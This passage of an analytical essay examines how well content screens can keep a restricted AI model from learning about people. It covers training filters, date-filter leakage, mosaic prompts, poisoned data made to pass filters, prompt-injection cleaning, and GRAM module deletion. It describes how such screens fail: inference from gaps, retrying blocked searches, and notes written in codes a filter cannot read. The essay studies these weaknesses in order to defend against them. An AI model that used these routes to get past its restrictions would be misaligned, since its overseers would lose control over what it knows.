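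When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The token filter caused a slight drop in biology but no visible drop in other subjects.

Filtering the training data didn't require perfect labels. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, the filter got much worse, but a low threshold could make up for a poor classifier. The filter then removed nearly all the medicine and a lot of other text, and a large enough model could still learn the other subjects from what was left. A model in use can't make up for blocked text this way, so if the screen blocks the only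 page that gives the conductivity of a mixture, the model has to do without the number.

### Is "about people" a subject?

Medicine has its own vocabulary, and weapons largely do too, but psychology shares most of its words with other subjects. A filter that looks for psychological words could wrongly remove text about battery cells that suffer stress, fatigue and ageing or have a memory, or about solvents that accept protons. It could also miss a comment in a test log such as "31 again?", which has no word about people but still shows that somebody is annoyed.

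Outside text about people may be hard to screen. Other researchers found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity, whereas Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest that medical tokens stand out to a filtered model because they were rare in its training data, while toxic language consists of ordinary words in an unusual context. Text about people resembles toxic language in this respect, so a screen has to judge how words are used in context, and a list of terms will not help much.

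The material is also scattered. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from occasional phrases in English documents. Remarks about people appear in technical documents in the same way, half a sentence at a time.

Names, email addresses and job titles are fairly easy to label because they have a recognisable form. Acknowledgements and discussion threads take more judgement, but two careful readers would probably agree on most of them. Nobody can label the reasons behind a choice of solvents, because no particular words contain them.

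A large modern model would judge context much better than a classifier with 224 million parameters, so a laboratory could screen somewhat more accurately by using more computing. It would still have to decide what to remove, including whether a remark like "a referee asked for a third electrode" counts as being about people. Chen and colleagues thought their written description may have failed partly because harm is too nuanced to specify in a short prompt, and "about people" looks no easier to specify. Unlike the errors in Rathi and Radford's test, the screen's errors won't be random. A screen for people will tend to miss dry, technical-sounding remarks, which may well be the ones a restricted model can use.

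### What changes when the model is running

Even a simple date filter fails on live web pages. Forecasting researchers like to test models on questions whose answers are already known, so they limit the model's searches to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked 38,879 pages that Google returned under such a limit. A third contained later information, and for 71% of the questions at least one page revealed a major part of the answer. Some publishers had updated old articles. In another case, a 2016 article was harmless, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A laboratory that approves a page once has therefore not screened what is added to it later.

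El Lahib and colleagues also found pages that leaked answers by omission. A timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which answered whether there would be one by 2024. A screened folder can leak in the same way. If screening removes the review forms for formulations 1 to 30 but the reference numbers in the test log skip 31, the model can infer that somebody stopped formulation 31.

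A training filter works on a fixed set of documents, but a running model can respond to what the screen blocks. If a search for why formulation 31 failed returns nothing, the model will probably try other words. If each attempt has a 1% chance of returning a page that the screen should have blocked, ten attempts have a nearly 10% chance of returning at least one such page. Even when every page is allowed, the choice of pages can reveal information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 prominently shows American results, presumably because the search engine has learned what people now mean by the date.

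*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines text and code that people publish to spoil AI training, some of it written to get past filters. One source, Poison Fountain, offers faulty code, 93.6% of which passed the filters StarCoder2's developers used. Another common filter, which rates educational value, scored Poison Fountain's text above ordinary web text, perhaps because most of it reads like technical documentation. These filters check quality rather than subject, and the material wasn't meant to teach models about people. But someone trying to get a persuasive page to the electrolyte model would have reason to make it look like a data sheet.

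Screening can also fail when texts that are harmless on their own become harmful in combination. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a user who wants a program that secretly records what someone types. The user asks a chatbot for an email inviting people to download a file, a function that logs keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each request comes in a separate conversation, and each answer would pass a filter. The researchers call this a mosaic prompt, and a filter that judges one text at a time can't stop it.

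A model that reads many documents can infer things that no single document reveals, even if nobody planned it. Suppose a laboratory's rota shows when the reviewer will be away, and the minutes of a meeting give the sponsor's deadline. Both documents would pass most screens, but together they show when someone else will have to approve a formulation in a hurry.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that the attack works only if the user already knows how the pieces fit together. This helps a restricted model's developers when fitting them together requires knowledge of psychology, but hardly at all when it only requires working with dates. The screen could check each new page together with every page the model has already read, but rereading them all each time would take about two million page readings for 2,000 pages.

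### How many pages get through?

Suppose, as an illustration, that the electrolyte model reads 2,000 web pages during a project, that 30% of them contain material about people, and that the screen misses 1% of those. The number that get through is, on average,

2,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 6

If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99<sup>600</sup> ≈ 99.8%

Better screens help slowly:

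| Miss rate | Pages that get through, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 0.06 | 6% |

The screen's misses probably wouldn't be independent. If it often failed to catch troubleshooting threads, for example, it might let through 60 pages in one project out of ten and none in the others. The average would still be six pages per project, but the chance of any leak in a given project would fall to 10%, and the leaks that did occur would be larger.

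Blocking pages also removes useful material. In the example, the screen blocks 594 pages that contain material about people. Most of them presumably contain chemistry too, which is why the model opened them. If the screen also wrongly blocks 5% of the other 1,400 pages, the model loses 664 pages, about a third of its reading.

A 1% miss rate may be optimistic. Wang and colleagues used a language model to detect pages that exposed the answer to a medical test question. On one of their tests, it found 83.3% of the cases that people had found. At that rate, 100 of the 600 pages would get through, though the figure seems to rest on only about a dozen cases.

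The best evidence on a working screen comes from forecasting research. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) limited searches by date and had a separate model check each result before the forecasting model saw it. The checking model saw each result's title, web address, date and extract but never the question, so its choice of what to let through could not reveal the answer. In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the check, 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the date limit.

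That 1.37% is the share of leaks among the results that passed. It allows a rough estimate of the miss rate, which is the share of all leaks that passed. In a separate comparison, the check kept 40–43% of results. At that rate, it would pass about 420 of every 1,000 results, including roughly six leaks, and remove 580. Even if all 580 were leaks, the miss rate would be about 1%. Ma and colleagues report that the check also removed some permitted material, so the true rate was probably higher. Checking a date is also much easier than checking whether a passage is about people.

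Screened search still helped. One model, GLM-5, scored 45.5 without search, 56.1 with screened search and 72.5 with the date limit alone. Some of the gain from removing the screen came from answers it was meant to hide, and some may have come from harmless results it had also blocked. Ma and colleagues can't say how much came from each.

### When one page is enough

The effect of six pages depends on what they contain. El Lahib and colleagues gave a model an average of 73.5 pages without later information, and its forecasts were no better than with no pages. When they gave it only the pages that revealed the answer, 2.6 on average, its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, which is 0.25 for always answering 50%) fell from 0.24 to 0.13. On one of Wang and colleagues' medical tests, an agent got 97.5% of questions right when it had read a page with the answer, compared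 with 72.5% on the whole test with search switched off.

One page is therefore enough when it states what the model needs, such as the flash point below which the reviewer rejects a formulation. But six stray pages of general psychology add very little, so a screen that stops 99% of such material is probably adequate. Narrow skills fall in between, because a model can learn them from a handful of good examples, as Gemini did with a few matching Kalamang sentences.

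Pages from the open web are mostly about strangers, so a screen with a 1% miss rate may be good enough for web search. It is a poor way to protect the shared folder, because if it checks 40 review forms at that rate, there is a 33% chance that the model gets at least one. The laboratory knows which files are review forms because its own staff filled them in, so it can move them to another drive instead. This takes an afternoon and avoids the screen's errors, although copies and quotations in the minutes will remain.

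### Cleaning text instead of blocking it

If the laboratory limits the model to approved sources, it doesn't have to judge each page. The same is true of davidad's octopus standard and gated databases. Because pages change, the laboratory would have to give the model saved copies of what it approves. Storing the copies is cheap, but approving material takes time and the copies go out of date, as with the offline library.

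A screen can instead cut names and discussion from a page and keep the chemistry. This is close to what Rathi and Radford did with placeholders, although they did it in training and nobody seems to have measured it on pages about people. Once someone has built the classifier, running it on 2,000 pages takes very little compute. But cutting only the names from a dispute about an electrode leaves the dispute in place, and cutting the dispute too removes a fact about the electrode, which is that the result is doubtful. A model with web search may also recover some of the names, as the experiments with anonymous interviews showed.

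A more thorough method uses two models. An ordinary model reads the page and passes only the technical content to the restricted model. Security researchers use this arrangement against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or email. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a model that cleans the output of an agent's tools missed 0.47% of the attacks in a standard test and never raised a false alarm. Average input fell from 3,764 tokens to 2,036 because the cleaned text was shorter, while output rose from 303 to 1,675 because the cleaning model has to write the text out again.

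An instruction such as "forward this file" is much easier to spot in a table of search results than a reviewer's opinion is in a paper, so 0.47% is a best case. The first model also has knowledge of humans, and its summaries may restate their judgements as facts about chemistry. For example, if a page reports that a referee disliked mixtures with a flash point under 35°C, the summary could read "flash points under 35°C are unsuitable", which keeps the preference but omits the referee.

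Summarising a page doesn't remove every effect of reading it, either. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* found that web pages made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, and that their willingness stayed high when the experimenters summarised the pages, cut them into chunks or added a safety filter. The harmful content came from the models' own knowledge, and the pages only prompted it. A restricted model would know less about people, but it may know plenty about chemicals.

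In the safest version, the first model can only fill in a form. A form with eight three-digit numbers can carry at most about 80 bits, while a 400-token page can carry 6,800 at the earlier rate of 17 bits per token. But the laboratory loses any information the form has no field for, such as the fact that a mixture turned yellow after a week.

Any of these screens also makes the system slower and harder to maintain. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, lists delay and complexity among the drawbacks of content filters, and warns that filters may need retraining when the text they see changes. Web text changes constantly, so a filter that screens web pages may need retraining often.

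### Notes that outlast the session

Agents often keep notes so that they can continue a task in a later session. Without notes, six missed pages in one session have no effect on the next, but notes can carry over what the model learned from those pages. After 20 sessions of the same size, the notes could contain information from as many as 120 missed pages.

Screening the electrolyte model's notes to itself is harder than screening web pages, because the model both writes and reads the notes and could use a code that the filter does not know. The author of an ordinary web page shares no code with the model. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues also proved that a filter cannot reliably judge a model's output by its meaning if the recipient may know such a code. Any harmless text could encode a harmful one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. The proof covers what a model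 writes, not what it reads, and assumes that the model can apply the code.

This can happen without anyone planning it. If the model turns the reviewer's distrust of single-cell results into a rule in its notes, as in the earlier example, a screen can't distinguish it from a genuine rule without a record of where the model got it.

If the system attaches to each note a list of the files that were in the context when the model wrote it, the laboratory can delete every note whose list includes a review form. Glukhov and colleagues recommend going further and borrowing access control from computer security, where the system tracks which sources are trusted and limits where their content can flow. A session that had opened a review form could still write notes, but no design session could read them. Design sessions would also lose any useful chemistry in those notes, and somebody may have to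 repeat the work.

A stricter option would let the model use only texts that somebody has approved beforehand. The model's own notes would then have to be fixed forms, which could record formulation, temperature and conductivity but could not contain a sentence. The model would start each session with its measurements but without any of the lessons it had drawn from them.

### Changing the model

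Other methods act on the model instead of the text. Of these, only circuit breaking has some evidence that it can stop a model from using a page in its context. An easier option might be to raise an alarm when the model reads restricted material. Rathi and Radford fitted a simple detector to the internal states of their filtered models. It distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as the same detector did on an unfiltered model, especially in larger models, but it was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

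This is mildly encouraging for Garrabrant's idea of watching for any thought about people, because it suggests that a filtered model still responds differently to the missing subject. But the model may be responding only to unfamiliar text, in which case it could respond the same way to a paper on a new class of solvents.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method in this group, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds a small module to each layer of a model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared weights learn from it only some of the time, so knowledge of virology collects in the module. Developers can then delete the module after training. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, the model left after deletion closely matched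 one trained on filtered data. One training run produced five versions of the model, with different subjects removed, using a fifth of the computing that five separate runs would take.

GRAM works better than ordinary filtering when labels are missing, which would help with a subject as hard to label as people. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, ordinary filtering left a model that predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%. They think that once a module has specialised, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject. But they removed the labels at random, and they list non-random label errors as an open question.

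The larger obstacle is the amount of text about people. Each sensitive subject in Roland and colleagues' main experiment made up about 0.25% of the training data, but text about people is a large part of everything people write, so a module for it might have to be as big as the rest of the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that some knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. The company has not used GRAM in any of its products, and Roland and colleagues don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

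Deleting a GRAM module removes knowledge from the model's weights. Roland and colleagues tested whether further training could restore that knowledge, but they report no test in which the model had the missing material in its context. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions from an abstract, and GRAM imitates filtering, so a model without its virology module could probably do the same.

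A reader of Roland and colleagues' announcement asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn missing knowledge from their context. The reply was that it would, because a company that runs its own model can monitor the context, and because the model would first have to take in millions of tokens of virology. That much text would be hard to overlook, but a description of a reviewer's habits may fit on a single form, so screening could miss it more easily.
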